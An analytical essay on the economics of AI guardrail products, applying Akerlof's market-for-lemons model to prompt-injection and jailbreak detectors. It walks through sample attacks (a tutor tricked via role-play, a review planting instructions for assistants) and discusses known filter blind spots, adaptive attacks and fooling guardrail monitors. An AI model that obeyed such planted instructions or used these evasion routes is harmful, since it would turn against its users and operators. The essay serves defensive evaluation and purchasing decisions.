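# Information asymmetry and the market for lemons in AI guardrail products

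## Guardrail products, their buyers and what robustness means

A guardrail product is software that inspects an AI model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags attacks. Vendors also sell it as an AI firewall or AI gateway. Its buyers are companies that use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for jobs such as answering customers, summarising documents or sending email. They buy it to stop outsiders from steering the model into leaking data or misusing its access.

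Buyers can easily see a guardrail product's features, but it is much harder for them to tell whether it will stop an attacker who is trying to get around it. Economists call a market a "market for lemons" when buyers cannot see quality and so pay only for the average, which drives out the better goods. Judging whether guardrail products trade in such a market requires knowing what the attacks are, how the products work, what makes one product better than another, and who chooses them.

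### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer or operator forbids. Suppose a school uses a language model as a maths tutor and instructs it to give hints but never final answers. A pupil tells the tutor that it is playing the answer key in a class play and asks it to read its lines for question 7. If the tutor gives the answer, the pupil has jailbroken it.

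A prompt injection is an instruction in content that a model reads, which makes the model act against its user or operator. SC Media points out that a product review can contain one. If a shopper asks an assistant to summarise the reviews of a kettle, and one review tells AI assistants to call it the best kettle ever made, the summary may praise the kettle for that reason. The shopper did nothing wrong and may never learn why. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a more serious variant, in which an AI agent (a model that can take actions) receives an email and treats its text as orders from the agent's owner.

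The two terms overlap in use. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, counts jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. Vendors tend to treat them separately. Microsoft, for example, offers separate controls for "user prompt attacks" and "indirect attacks". The separation is useful because the attacker may be a user, like the pupil who attacks the tutor directly, or someone who never uses the targeted assistant, like the author of the kettle review.

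Both attacks work because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. Databases once had a similar weakness, because attackers could type commands into web forms meant for data. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no such separation, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes injection detectors and other current defences as attempts to add the distinction on top.

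Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's August 2026 list of risks, for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. It would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few clean cases reach the public databases because security teams fight injection hard. That may be right, though the count would also be low if few attackers had tried yet. OWASP recommends limiting what the model can reach, on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get past its defences.

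### One message from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a company's assistant for the weather in Tokyo. The question first goes through the input check. In Amazon's product, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the software runs all the checks the customer has enabled at the same time. If any check finds a violation, the user gets a prepared refusal instead of the model's answer. The weather question passes, and the model generates a response.

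The tool-call check applies when the model proposes to call a weather service to answer the question. In OpenAI's example for *Prompt Injection Detection*, which uses the same question, the model proposes both the weather lookup and a transfer of 1,000 to an unknown recipient. The guardrail compares each call with the user's request and halts because the transfer has nothing to do with the weather. An instruction that an attacker planted in a page the model read earlier could produce such a call. The guardrail also checks what the tool returns, and stops the response if the weather service sends back the user's bank balance along with the temperature.

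The model then writes its reply, which goes through the output check. Amazon's software can replace the whole reply or mask only the sensitive parts. The product keeps a log throughout. The log in TrueFoundry's gateway shows what each check examined, found and changed, and how long it took.

Many installations leave some of these points unchecked. In Microsoft's product, the two tool checks are still in preview. An agent's own guardrail also completely replaces the underlying model's, so if the agent's guardrail has no control for tool calls, those calls run unscanned. TrueFoundry's output checks do not run when the reply streams to the user word by word. Customers can also set a guardrail to log suspected attacks without blocking them. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends starting in such a mode, called "inspect only", and Check Point's *Policies* describes a similar "Detect"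 mode.

Vendors disclose some limits in public documentation, which attackers can also read. For example, Google Cloud's product examines each message without considering the rest of the conversation, and it does not decode text in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits.

### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest check is a rule, such as a list of banned words or a cap on length. Rules take almost no computing power to run, but they miss anything their author did not foresee. The second design is a small classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score how closely a text resembles an attack. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known family of these classifiers. The third design uses a general-purpose language model as a judge, with written instructions on what to look for. Flowable, which documents these designs for its own workflow software, suggests combining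 them, with rules for obvious problems, outside services for standard safety checks, and a language model last, for questions that depend on context.

Judges are slow. OpenAI's guardrail, for example, takes a median of about 1.5 seconds with its default model, and it runs at every step of a conversation. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers and found that neither judges nor specialised classifiers did best on every task. On plainly harmful content, the best of each caught about the same share, but the classifiers were about five times as fast. The judges did better on jailbreaks. They wrongly flagged a median of 14.2% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, against 50.4% for the specialised detectors, which seem to react more to a message's odd form than to its intent. On prompt injection, two specialised detectors led by a wide margin,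 although the judges' instructions covered harm in general, not injection.

Red Hat objects, more basically, that a filter has to be quick, so it usually runs on a less capable model than the one it protects. An attacker can then hide a request in a puzzle that only the larger model can solve. An equally capable guard would slow every message and raise its cost. The argument is sound, but capability may matter less than it suggests. Among the judges that Waibl and colleagues tested, newer or larger models rarely caught more attacks. Their main advantage was fewer false alarms.

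Classifiers and judges return a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as an attack. In OpenAI's sample configuration the threshold is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guardrail blocks a tool call that scores 0.72 and allows one that scores 0.68. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages.

The labels for filter strength follow no common standard. "High" is the strictest setting for Amazon's filters against harmful content. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, it blocks anything the classifier rates as harmful with high, medium or low confidence. In Google's product, "High" is the most lenient setting and flags only near-certain violations. A company that compared the two products with both set to "High" would be comparing Amazon's strictest setting with Google's most lenient.

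Vendors' starting settings also differ. Google Cloud advises customers to start with the middle or lenient setting for detecting prompt injections and jailbreaks. Check Point's product, formerly Lakera Guard, defaults to the strictest of four levels, which the company calls "Paranoid". Waibl and colleagues tested Lakera Guard at its default and found that it caught 95.3% of jailbreaks, the highest share of any system they tested. It also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. The strict default may explain much of both results.

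### Attack success rates and robustness

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get through. It depends on the set of attacks used and on what counts as getting through. *SelfGrader* (2026) distinguishes attempts that get past the guardrail from those that get past both the guardrail and the model behind it. If a guardrail stops 70 attacks out of 100 and the model refuses 20 of the remaining 30, then 30% got past the guardrail and the attack success rate is 10%. Someone who hears only the second figure will credit the guardrail with stopping the 20 attacks that the model refused.

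The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the product wrongly blocks. Even a low rate matters, because attacks are usually a tiny part of the traffic. If an assistant handles 10,000 messages a day and ten are attacks, a 1% false positive rate means it wrongly blocks about 100 messages, or ten for every attack. This rate too depends on the test set. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) recorded 0.6% for PromptGuard, a jailbreak detector, on its benign prompts. *BELLS-O* wrapped its benign prompts in jailbreak-style text, and every dedicated jailbreak detector averaged above 25%, including the newer Prompt Guard 2. A company whose customers never write in that style will see a rate nearer 0.6%.

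A static test runs a product against a fixed list of known attacks, which stay the same however the product responds. *BELLS-O* is static by design and excludes attacks that a program refines against a particular target. The choice of list matters even when the attacks don't adapt, so *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) ran static tests of LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner, on two kinds of data, one drawn from the same source as the study's training examples and the other from elsewhere.

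An adaptive attacker studies a particular defence and changes the attack until it works. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) tested its own defence against both static and adaptive attacks. In the static test, the researchers collected prompts that had already broken the model and counted how many the defence caught. In the adaptive test, which they call more rigorous, they ran two automated attack methods against the defended model, so the search for a working prompt took place with the defence switched on.

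An example with invented numbers shows how much the two results can differ. Product A lets through 4 attacks from a list of 200 known ones, an attack success rate of 2%. An attacker then picks 20 forbidden tasks and allows 50 tries at each. If every try had an independent 2% chance, the attacker would have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once on a given task. Real tries are not independent, since the same trick reworded tends to fail for the same reason. But an adaptive attacker drops what fails and builds on what nearly worked. If that raises the average chance per try to 4%, the same formula gives success on about 87% of the tasks, or 17 of the 20. Counting each task as one attempt, the product's attack success rate against this attacker is then about 87%, compared with 2% on the list at the same threshold.

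Two products can also rank differently on the static test and against an adaptive attacker. Suppose product B lets through 20 of the 200 listed attacks, or 10%, because it has learned fewer of the familiar phrasings. It also compares every tool call with the user's request, a check that is harder to fool with clever wording, and the adaptive attacker succeeds on only 6 of the 20 tasks. Product A looks five times as good on the static test, but B is the better purchase for a company that expects determined attackers.

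Robustness is how well a defence holds against the strongest adaptive attacker it will plausibly face. That attacker depends on the buyer, so a product can be robust enough for a recipe site worried about bored teenagers but not for a bank facing organised criminals. Comparisons of products should also include the false positive rate, because a product that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

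### Sellers and buyers

On 20 November 2026, the online directory *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (Agent Security Index, 2026) listed 17 such products, five of which were open source or had an open-source edition. Vendors include the start-ups Lasso Security and NeuralTrust, as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer guardrails as part of their cloud services. Among model developers, Meta gives away Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, and OpenAI publishes the tool-call check described above.

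The large security firms mostly entered this market through acquisitions. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* puts Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI at $650 million and CrowdStrike's purchase of Pangea at $260 million. Check Point and F5 bought Lakera and CalypsoAI within about two weeks of each other in September 2025, according to Superblocks' *13 Best Generative AI Security Tools I Compared for 2026* (2026), a buying guide by a software vendor. Such firms often sell the guardrail as part of a wider platform, which affects how far it has to compete on its own quality. Ownership can also determine whether a product continues to be developed. A year after Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI, the project page for Protect AI's LLM Guard announced the end of its development and maintenance.

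The buyer's chief information security officer is responsible for the risk and commonly makes the final decision. Engineers have to build the product into the application, and they are the first to hear when it slows replies or blocks customers. Some start-ups sell directly to engineers. Arcjet (2026), for example, pitches its protection for AI agents to engineering teams as something that ships inside their code. Compliance staff need records to show an auditor or a regulator, and vendors cater to them too. F5 advertises ready-made guardrails for the EU's AI Act and for payment-card rules, along with "audit-ready" logs.

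Procurement staff usually negotiate the price without a public figure to work from, since Superblocks found that nearly every enterprise product in its comparison is sold by individual quote. Some companies buy through an agreement they already have, as with Cisco's product, and others buy through resellers. Alspach (2026) chose the tools in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Tools Of 2026*, written for the trade magazine CRN, partly for the opportunities they offer resellers, so the adviser who recommends a product may also earn money from its sale.

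## The market for lemons: how hidden quality drives out good products

A buyer who gets a private price quote and a reseller's recommendation still doesn't know whether the product is robust. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof described what can happen to a whole market when sellers know how good a product is and buyers don't. His example was used cars, "lemon" being American slang for a bad one.

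Someone who buys a new car knows only the odds that it is a good one, but has a much better idea after driving it for a while. A second-hand buyer can't tell a good car from a lemon, so both sell at the same price. Owners of lemons are happy to sell at that price, but owners of good cars would get less than their cars are worth, so they keep them. Most of the cars on sale are therefore lemons, and Akerlof offered this as the reason a car loses so much of its price when it leaves the showroom.

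### What the argument assumes

Akerlof's argument rests on five premises, and a market may escape the problem if any of them fails.

Quality has to vary. If every guardrail product were equally robust, buyers would have nothing to find out.

Hidden quality drives out good products only if sellers know the quality of what they sell. Akerlof notes that if owners and buyers share the same estimate of each car's quality, trade goes ahead much as it would under full information, at a price based on the quality they expect. No owner then has private knowledge that would justify holding a good car back. Guardrail products may not meet this condition, since the financial cryptographer Ian Grigg denies that sellers of security know how good their products are.

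Buyers must be unable to see quality before they pay, but Akerlof assumes they know the average quality and offer a price to match.

The lemons problem arises only if better products cost more to supply. *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (2025) notes that if costs fell as quality rose, selection would be favourable, meaning that the sellers with the best products would be the most eager to trade. A guardrail vendor might be in that position if its customers' traffic supplied it with new attacks to learn from, because a smaller rival would have to pay researchers to invent them. But skilled testers and more capable models cost money, so a more robust guardrail probably costs more to supply in most cases.

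Finally, hidden quality drives out good products only if no institution closes the gap between what sellers and buyers know. Akerlof listed several intended to do so. Guarantees move the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by avoiding everything else sold under it. Licences do a similar job for doctors and barbers. Sellers can also signal quality, but this works only if the cost of the signal differs enough between good and bad sellers, according to *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences published when Akerlof shared the Nobel prize in economics.

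*The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem* (2023) uses a hypothetical vehicle agency, which certifies quality truthfully and for free, to show how much a single institution could do. The owner of the best car gets a certificate because it can only raise the price. Buyers then expect less of the cars without one, so the owner of the next-best car gets one too, and so on. Eventually every owner is willing to sell except the owners of lemons, who were the only willing sellers before certification. This works only if the certificate is true and measures the quality that buyers care about.

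### How trade unravels

When cars come in only two grades, the lemons still sell. Akerlof also worked out a case with every grade in between, in which no cars sell.

Let quality x be spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. At a price p of up to 2, only owners of cars with quality p or lower will sell, so the average quality of the cars for sale is p/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. Above a price of 2, every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So nobody buys at any price.

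The market collapses in steps. If buyers first expect the average quality of all the cars, which is 1, they offer 1.5. Owners of cars better than 1.5 then withdraw. The average of the remaining cars is 0.75, so buyers lower their offer to 1.125, and owners of cars between 1.125 and 1.5 withdraw too. Each round cuts the offer by a quarter, so after ten cuts it is about 0.08.

With full information and buyers rich enough to pay, selling the cars would have produced an average gain of half a unit per car, all of which is lost. Akerlof therefore included in the cost of dishonesty both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that never takes place.

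Whether the market collapses completely depends on how much more buyers value a car than its owner does. If they valued it at more than twice its worth to the owner, the same calculation would leave trade intact. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, proved that under broad conditions a market with hidden quality keeps at least a constant fraction of the possible gains from trade. In one of their examples, a seller names the price of an item whose quality is either 1 or 2, and people differ in how much they care about quality. Some sellers with good items ask a price so high that few buyers accept it. Sellers with poor items would rather ask less and be surer of a sale, so buyers can trust that the expensive items are good. Some worthwhile sales fail at the high price, but the market keeps two-thirds of the possible gains.

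Durvasula and Roughgarden also show how the conditions can fail. Suppose a seller learns only whether an item's quality is below some low threshold. Buyers may assume that anyone willing to sell has received bad news. They then offer so little that only sellers with bad news accept, which makes the assumption correct. If one seller in ten receives bad news, their formulas imply that the market keeps less than 1% of the possible gains. Yet the same market could also settle into an outcome that preserves a fixed share of the gains, however rare the bad news. Hidden quality alone therefore doesn't establish that bad products will drive out good ones. The outcome also depends on what buyers infer from a vendor's eagerness to sell.

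### A guardrail market with two kinds of product

As a hypothetical example, suppose guardrail products come in two kinds. A robust one costs the vendor 300 per customer to supply and is worth 400 to the customer, while a weak one costs 50 and is worth 100. Both are worth selling, since a robust product creates a gain of 100 and a weak one a gain of 50, and the price determines how the vendor and customer divide that gain.

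Buyers can't tell the two apart, but they know that a share x of the products on sale is robust. The average product is worth 400x + 100(1 − x) to them, or 100 + 300x, and they will pay no more than that. A robust vendor won't sell for less than 300. Setting 100 + 300x equal to 300 gives x = 2/3, so robust vendors stay only if at least two-thirds of the products are robust. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences states the general rule that good sellers leave when a good product is worth more to them than the average product is worth to buyers.

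Now let x be 1/2, and suppose there are 100 customers and 100 vendors, each able to serve one customer. Buyers will pay up to 250. Each of the 50 robust vendors would lose at least 50 on a sale, so they leave. Buyers realise that only weak products remain and will pay at most 100, which is still enough for the weak vendors. The 50 weak vendors each sell one product, for a total gain of 2,500.

If buyers could see quality, the robust products would also sell, for between 300 and 400 each, and would add another 5,000 in value. Because they can't, the market loses two-thirds of its possible value. Fifty customers go without a product, though each would have paid 350 for a robust one and a vendor would have supplied it at that price.

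The calculation assumes that buyers know x, but real buyers may not. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the lemons 15%. Participants who saw no information about quality hardly improved their estimates of how many systems were lemons, even with practice. They used the systems too little when three in ten were lemons and too much when nine in ten were.

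Some participants saw an accuracy label, but a third of the lemons were also labeled "high". These participants chose fewer lemons, although the label helped less where lemons were common. Erlei and colleagues fixed the price and included no sellers who could leave the market, so their experiment tests only the buyers' side of the theory.

The guardrail example would change if buyers overestimated quality. If they believed that 70% of products were robust when only half were, they would pay up to 310 for products worth 250 on average. The market would appear to work because robust vendors could cover their costs and stay, but buyers would lose money on average.

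### Good vendors that leave and vendors that cut back

So far each vendor has had a product of fixed quality and could only sell it or leave the market. Economists call the result adverse selection, because the terms on offer attract the worse products. When sellers can choose the quality and invest too little in it because buyers can't see the choice, economists call the problem moral hazard.

*Information Security Economics* (Anderson and Moore, 2007) describes adverse selection as a problem of hidden information and moral hazard as a problem of hidden action. In the classic example of hidden action, an insured person takes more risks because the insurer isn't watching. Anderson and Moore suspect that something similar happened in banking. American banks had to refund customers who disputed a card payment unless they could show that the customer was lying, while British banks could usually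 refuse. British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, perhaps because staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and grew careless.

Moral hazard can begin in the guardrail market even when adverse selection would not. Suppose 70 of the 100 vendors sell robust products, which is above the two-thirds threshold, and every vendor charges 310, the most that buyers will pay. A robust vendor makes a profit of 10 per customer. If it quietly stopped the work that makes its product robust, its costs would fall by 250 per customer. Because it is only one vendor in 100, the average product's value and the market price would fall by just 3, so its profit per customer would rise to 257.

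Every other robust vendor has the same incentive to cut back. Once four have done so, the robust share is 66%, and the remaining robust vendors can no longer cover their costs. The incentive would exist even if all 100 vendors started out robust, since a vendor that cut back would clear 347 instead of 100. Akerlof traced the problem to buyers judging by the average, which means the return on good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers.

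Moral hazard suits software better than adverse selection does, because vendors spend most of their money up front. Anderson and Moore point out that the first copy of a program may cost millions and later copies almost nothing. Much of what makes a guardrail product robust is the research that goes into inventing attacks, retraining the classifier on them and testing it again. Suppose research accounts for 250 of the robust vendor's cost of 300, and running the product for a customer accounts for the other 50.

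When the price falls to 100, the owner of a good used car can keep it and drive it, but a vendor has no such use for a finished guardrail product. The vendor keeps selling because it still makes 50 on each customer over the running cost, though it has little reason to pay for more research. The product stays on sale under the same name while attackers learn to get past it, and it eventually becomes weak.

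Ordinary software can lose its security in much the same way. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues in *Certifying Ghosts* that AI agents now find flaws so cheaply that a product that passed every check can become exploitable without being changed. The author works for Alias Robotics, which builds AI agents for both attack and defence, but the point that security can lapse over time applies to guardrails regardless of this commercial interest.

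The number of customers also matters. Research that costs 25,000 adds 250 per customer for a vendor with 100 customers, but only 25 for a vendor with 1,000. The larger vendor could supply a robust product for 75 per customer and make money even at the price of a weak one, so adverse selection would not push it out of the market. But it would still save 25,000 by skipping the research, and it would lose no sales if buyers couldn't see the difference.

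Some of the cost of quality recurs with every customer. A more capable guard uses more computing on each message, so a vendor that relies on one might have to leave the market when prices fall. In most guardrail markets, some vendors would probably leave while others stayed and invested less in quality. This matters for the remedy, because a one-time certificate might bring back a vendor that had left, but it would give a vendor no reason to keep investing afterwards.

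### From used cars to computer security

The lemons argument became well known in computer security through Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge. People sometimes credit his December 2001 talk with starting security economics, though in *Security Economics* (2012) Anderson gives part of the credit to work with the economist Hal Varian at Berkeley, which led to the field's first workshop in June 2002.

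In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson asked why bad security products tend to drive out good ones even where vendors compete. He answered with Akerlof's model of a used-car market, which has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they start by offering $2,000. Only the owners of lemons will sell at that price, and it drops to $1,000. Anderson gave no data on the prices or market shares of security products. His evidence was that security specialists often complained about falling price and quality, which Akerlof's model would explain.

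Anderson also pointed out that the people who evaluate a product are often not the people who suffer when it fails, a problem that Akerlof's model leaves out. Managers often buy products they know are second-rate, because a big supplier's name makes them less likely to lose their jobs when something goes wrong. A security officer could choose a guardrail product in the same way, while the customers whose data leaks bear much of the harm. Better information would not help in this case, since the buyer already knows that the product is poor.

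In *A Security Market for Lemons* (2007), the security writer Bruce Schneier applied the argument to the Secustick, a USB memory stick whose maker said it erased itself after a number of wrong passwords. The stick cost $175 for one gigabyte, and various European governments used it, according to *Protected Memory Stick Easily Cracked*, a post by Martin_Sturm on the news site Slashdot. The technology site Tweakers.net then took the stick apart and found that a simple program could unlock it without the password, that it had no self-destruct feature, and that it did not encrypt the data.

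Kingston, a large maker of memory products, had just sent Schneier an encrypted drive of its own. Schneier, though a security expert, admitted in 2007 that he could not say whether it was better than the Secustick, because the makers' claims were the same. Certification was not enough to judge such products either. *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) reported that the security firm SySS had broken drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim, all of them certified under an American government standard. The drives' software sent the same string of characters to unlock them whatever the password, so SySS wrote a small tool that always sent it.

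The Secustick cost $175 for a gigabyte, which does not fit well with the simplest version of the theory, in which wary buyers drive the price down. Its buyers seem to have been more like those in the guardrail example who overestimate the share of robust products.

Schneier's explanation of why good products lose also goes beyond Akerlof's, in which buyers who can't see quality pay less for everything. Schneier's buyers choose by other things, such as price, features and ease of use, and a vendor can do well by competing on those. Secure design and testing take time, and security limits what a product can do, so the insecure rival is cheaper, reaches the market earlier and has more features. Schneier recalled that more than a hundred firewalls were competing in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that the few that won were easy to set up and did not annoy their users. Reviewers encouraged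 such choices by comparing what they could easily measure, such as how many packets of data a firewall handled per second.

Anderson and Moore concluded that if users can't tell a good antivirus product from a bad one, they might as well buy the $10 product as the better one for $20. The comparison with lemons is still used, and the Debate Security project later explored it in interviews with people in the industry.

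### Identical copies

Within months of Schneier's essay, the cryptographer Hal Finney objected that security products are not much like used cars. He made the argument in *interesting paper on the economics of security* (Finney, 2007), a mailing list post written after Anderson gave an invited talk on security economics in August 2007. Finney pointed out that every used car is unique and that nobody can know in advance how well it will run. He argued that a security product is more like other retail goods, with strengths and weaknesses that buyers can look up, and cited a recent public test of ten antivirus products that had found large differences among them.

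The objection is persuasive because copies of a program are identical. A mechanic who inspects one used car learns little about the next, but a good test of one copy of a program could inform every buyer. The Secustick case supports Finney. One website tested it, anyone could read the result, and the maker seems to have withdrawn it from sale.

Leichter (2007) replied in the same thread that buyers can get information about used cars too, for instance from an independent mechanic, but too few people pay for it. Leichter thought the major antivirus products were about equally good, and that a newcomer with a useless one would struggle to make money against them. Encryption software was much harder to test, and intrusion detection systems, which look for signs of an attack on a network, were black boxes that people bought on the vendor's reputation. Weimer (2007) doubted that even the antivirus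 tests measured the threats users faced, and added that sellers did not know the value of their products either.

Guardrail products are partly like antivirus software and partly like encryption software. Anyone can run a static test on them, as reviewers do with antivirus, but testing them against an adaptive attacker takes skill, time and money.

Suppose a proper adaptive test costs 2,000 and robust vendors can serve everyone, since they sell software. In the guardrail example, moving a customer from a weak product to a robust one raises the gain from the sale from 50 to 100. Across 100 customers, the improvement is worth 5,000, or 2.5 times the cost of the test. But no single customer could gain more than 100 from knowing the result, so none will spend 2,000 on the test. Each does better to wait for someone else to test the product and publish the result.

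A customer large enough to pay for a test on its own would still have little reason to publish the result. Competitors would get the information for free, and a bad result would show attackers where the customer was vulnerable. A vendor could pay instead, but Anderson warned that vendors who pay for their own evaluations look for the most lenient evaluator.

Large companies could protect themselves. When Lane (2010), in *FireStarter*, called antivirus a market for lemons, a reader commented that corporations have the leverage to test expensive products before they buy and to write penalties for poor performance into the contract, but conceded that many don't do so. Those that do may get a better product, but if they keep the results to themselves, a smaller company that buys the same product later can't learn from them.

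Researchers sometimes publish tests that no buyer paid for, as Waibl and colleagues did, but their test was static. An adaptive test has to start from scratch for each product, and Schneier observed that by the time anyone has tested a complex product, the vendor has a new version on the market. Once customers choose their own settings, their copies also differ, so published results for the vendor's defaults may be of little use in predicting how another installation performs.

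## Why a buyer cannot check robustness before or after purchase

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a shopper can judge by inspection, from experience goods, whose quality shows only in use. A shopper can see a coat's colour in the shop, but has to wear it in the rain to learn whether it keeps water out. Sellers of experience goods still have a reason to offer quality, because a disappointed customer will buy another brand next time.

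In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the category of credence goods. Even after using a credence good, a buyer can't judge its quality without paying for more information. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. A patient who feels well afterwards doesn't know whether the appendix was diseased, and a second expert's opinion costs money. The prospect of repeat business gives the seller of a credence good little reason to provide good value, since a customer who got poor value may still be satisfied.

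A guardrail product's logging and latency (the delay it adds) are search qualities, which a buyer can check before purchase. Its false alarms are mostly an experience quality, which the buyer learns about through use. Its blocking of known attacks looks like a search quality, but the results are easy to misread. Robustness is a credence quality, which the buyer cannot check even after purchase.

### What a trial shows

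During a trial, a company can see what the product logs and measure how quickly it processes a few thousand of the company's own messages.

Buyers usually discover false alarms after deployment, when the product blocks customers and they complain. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows how a buyer could learn about them sooner. Liu used two public benchmarks that simulate AI agents at work. AgentDojo covers tasks such as banking and travel, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a model or an attacker, so every output was harmless and anything a detector flagged was a false alarm.

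The 15 detectors in the study flagged from none to more than 90% of these outputs. Those that raised many false alarms on one benchmark tended to do so on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. PIGuard, an open-source detector, flagged a message that only confirmed a password change, and would have stopped 60% of AgentDojo's tasks.

Detectors' false alarm rates on ordinary text did not predict their rates on agents' tool outputs. The second version of Protect AI's detector flagged about 1% of emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 67% of τ-bench's. A company can cheaply run a detector on its own agents' outputs before buying it, and will learn more from that than from a vendor's false alarm rate on web pages or emails.

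How well a guardrail blocks known attacks is also easy to measure, because lists of attacks are public, but the result may hold only for the list tested. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs, and counted the attacks it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, an older benchmark built from emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. The correlation between the detectors' rankings on these two benchmarks was 0.01. Even between AgentDojo and τ-bench, which are both agent benchmarks, it was only 0.28. Prismor caught 72.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 15.2% of those in τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% and 95.2%.

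Training data explains much of this. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though not on the attacks that Liu used for the test. They had also trained it on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other attacks. Detectors benefited from training on text of the same form, rather than on the same attacks. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had been trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks' attacks.

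A small change in configuration can matter as much as the choice of product. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a general-purpose model as a judge with four versions of its instructions. Depending on the version, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of prompt injections and wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 18.9% of harmless inputs.

All of these tests were static. Liu notes that an attacker targeting a particular detector would lower its detection rate further, and treats the measured rates as upper bounds.

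### Why use does not reveal robustness

A buyer who can't measure a detector's robustness in a trial is unlikely to learn it from a year of use, because an attack that gets past the detector raises no alert and is logged as ordinary traffic. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, describes a test in which a detector was placed in front of an agent that reads web pages. A program that adapted its attempts then attacked the two together. Of the 862 attacks that succeeded, 848 were on pages that the detector had passed as safe.

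The agent's user might not notice a successful attack either. Of the successful attacks, 194 changed something in the agent's workspace, such as a file or a message. In 182 of those, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would have found nothing wrong.

Staff could look for missed attacks by reading the traffic, but privacy rules and contracts often forbid it. Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) point out in *CorrectGuard* that operators can then see what a guardrail decides but can't tell whether it is right. The researchers tried to solve this problem with a separate AI model that judges each of the guardrail's decisions, so that nobody has to read the messages.

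They tested the idea on 13 public datasets, each time using a separate model that had not been trained on the dataset in question. Granite Guardian, an open guardrail model, made the right decision 58% of the time on average. In 84% of cases, the best separate model could tell whether Granite Guardian was right, compared with 58% for trusting every decision. With Qwen3Guard, another open model, the gain was smaller, from 68% to 79%, and the separate model helped on only six of the 13 datasets. Such monitoring could turn part of a credence quality into an experience quality. But the datasets were fixed, and an attacker who can fool a guardrail may also learn to fool the model that checks it.

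A company may go a year without a known breach because no capable attacker tried. Suppose a buyer thinks a product is equally likely to be robust or weak, and that a determined attacker would succeed 10% of the time against a robust product and 80% of the time against a weak one. Suppose also that such an attacker has a 5% chance of appearing in a given year, and that the company would notice half of all successful attacks. A year without a known breach should then raise the buyer's estimate of the chance that the product is robust from 50% to only about 50.4%.

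The chance of a year with no known breach is then 99.75% with the robust product (1 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5) and 98% with the weak one (1 − 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5). Because these chances are so close, one such year raises the buyer's confidence that the product is robust only from 50% to 50.4%, and ten such years raise it to 54%.

If a determined attacker came every year, one year without a noticed breach would raise the buyer's confidence in the guardrail to 61%, or to 82% if the company noticed every breach. So the length of the record matters less than how often capable attackers try and how often the company would notice a breach, and buyers know little about either.

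The buyer would learn far more from a known breach. With the same figures, it would raise the probability that the product is weak from 50% to 89%. But by then the buyer would have suffered the harm that the product was meant to prevent.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Waiting for a real attacker is slow and costly, so the alternative is to hire or build one. The most thorough public attempt is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

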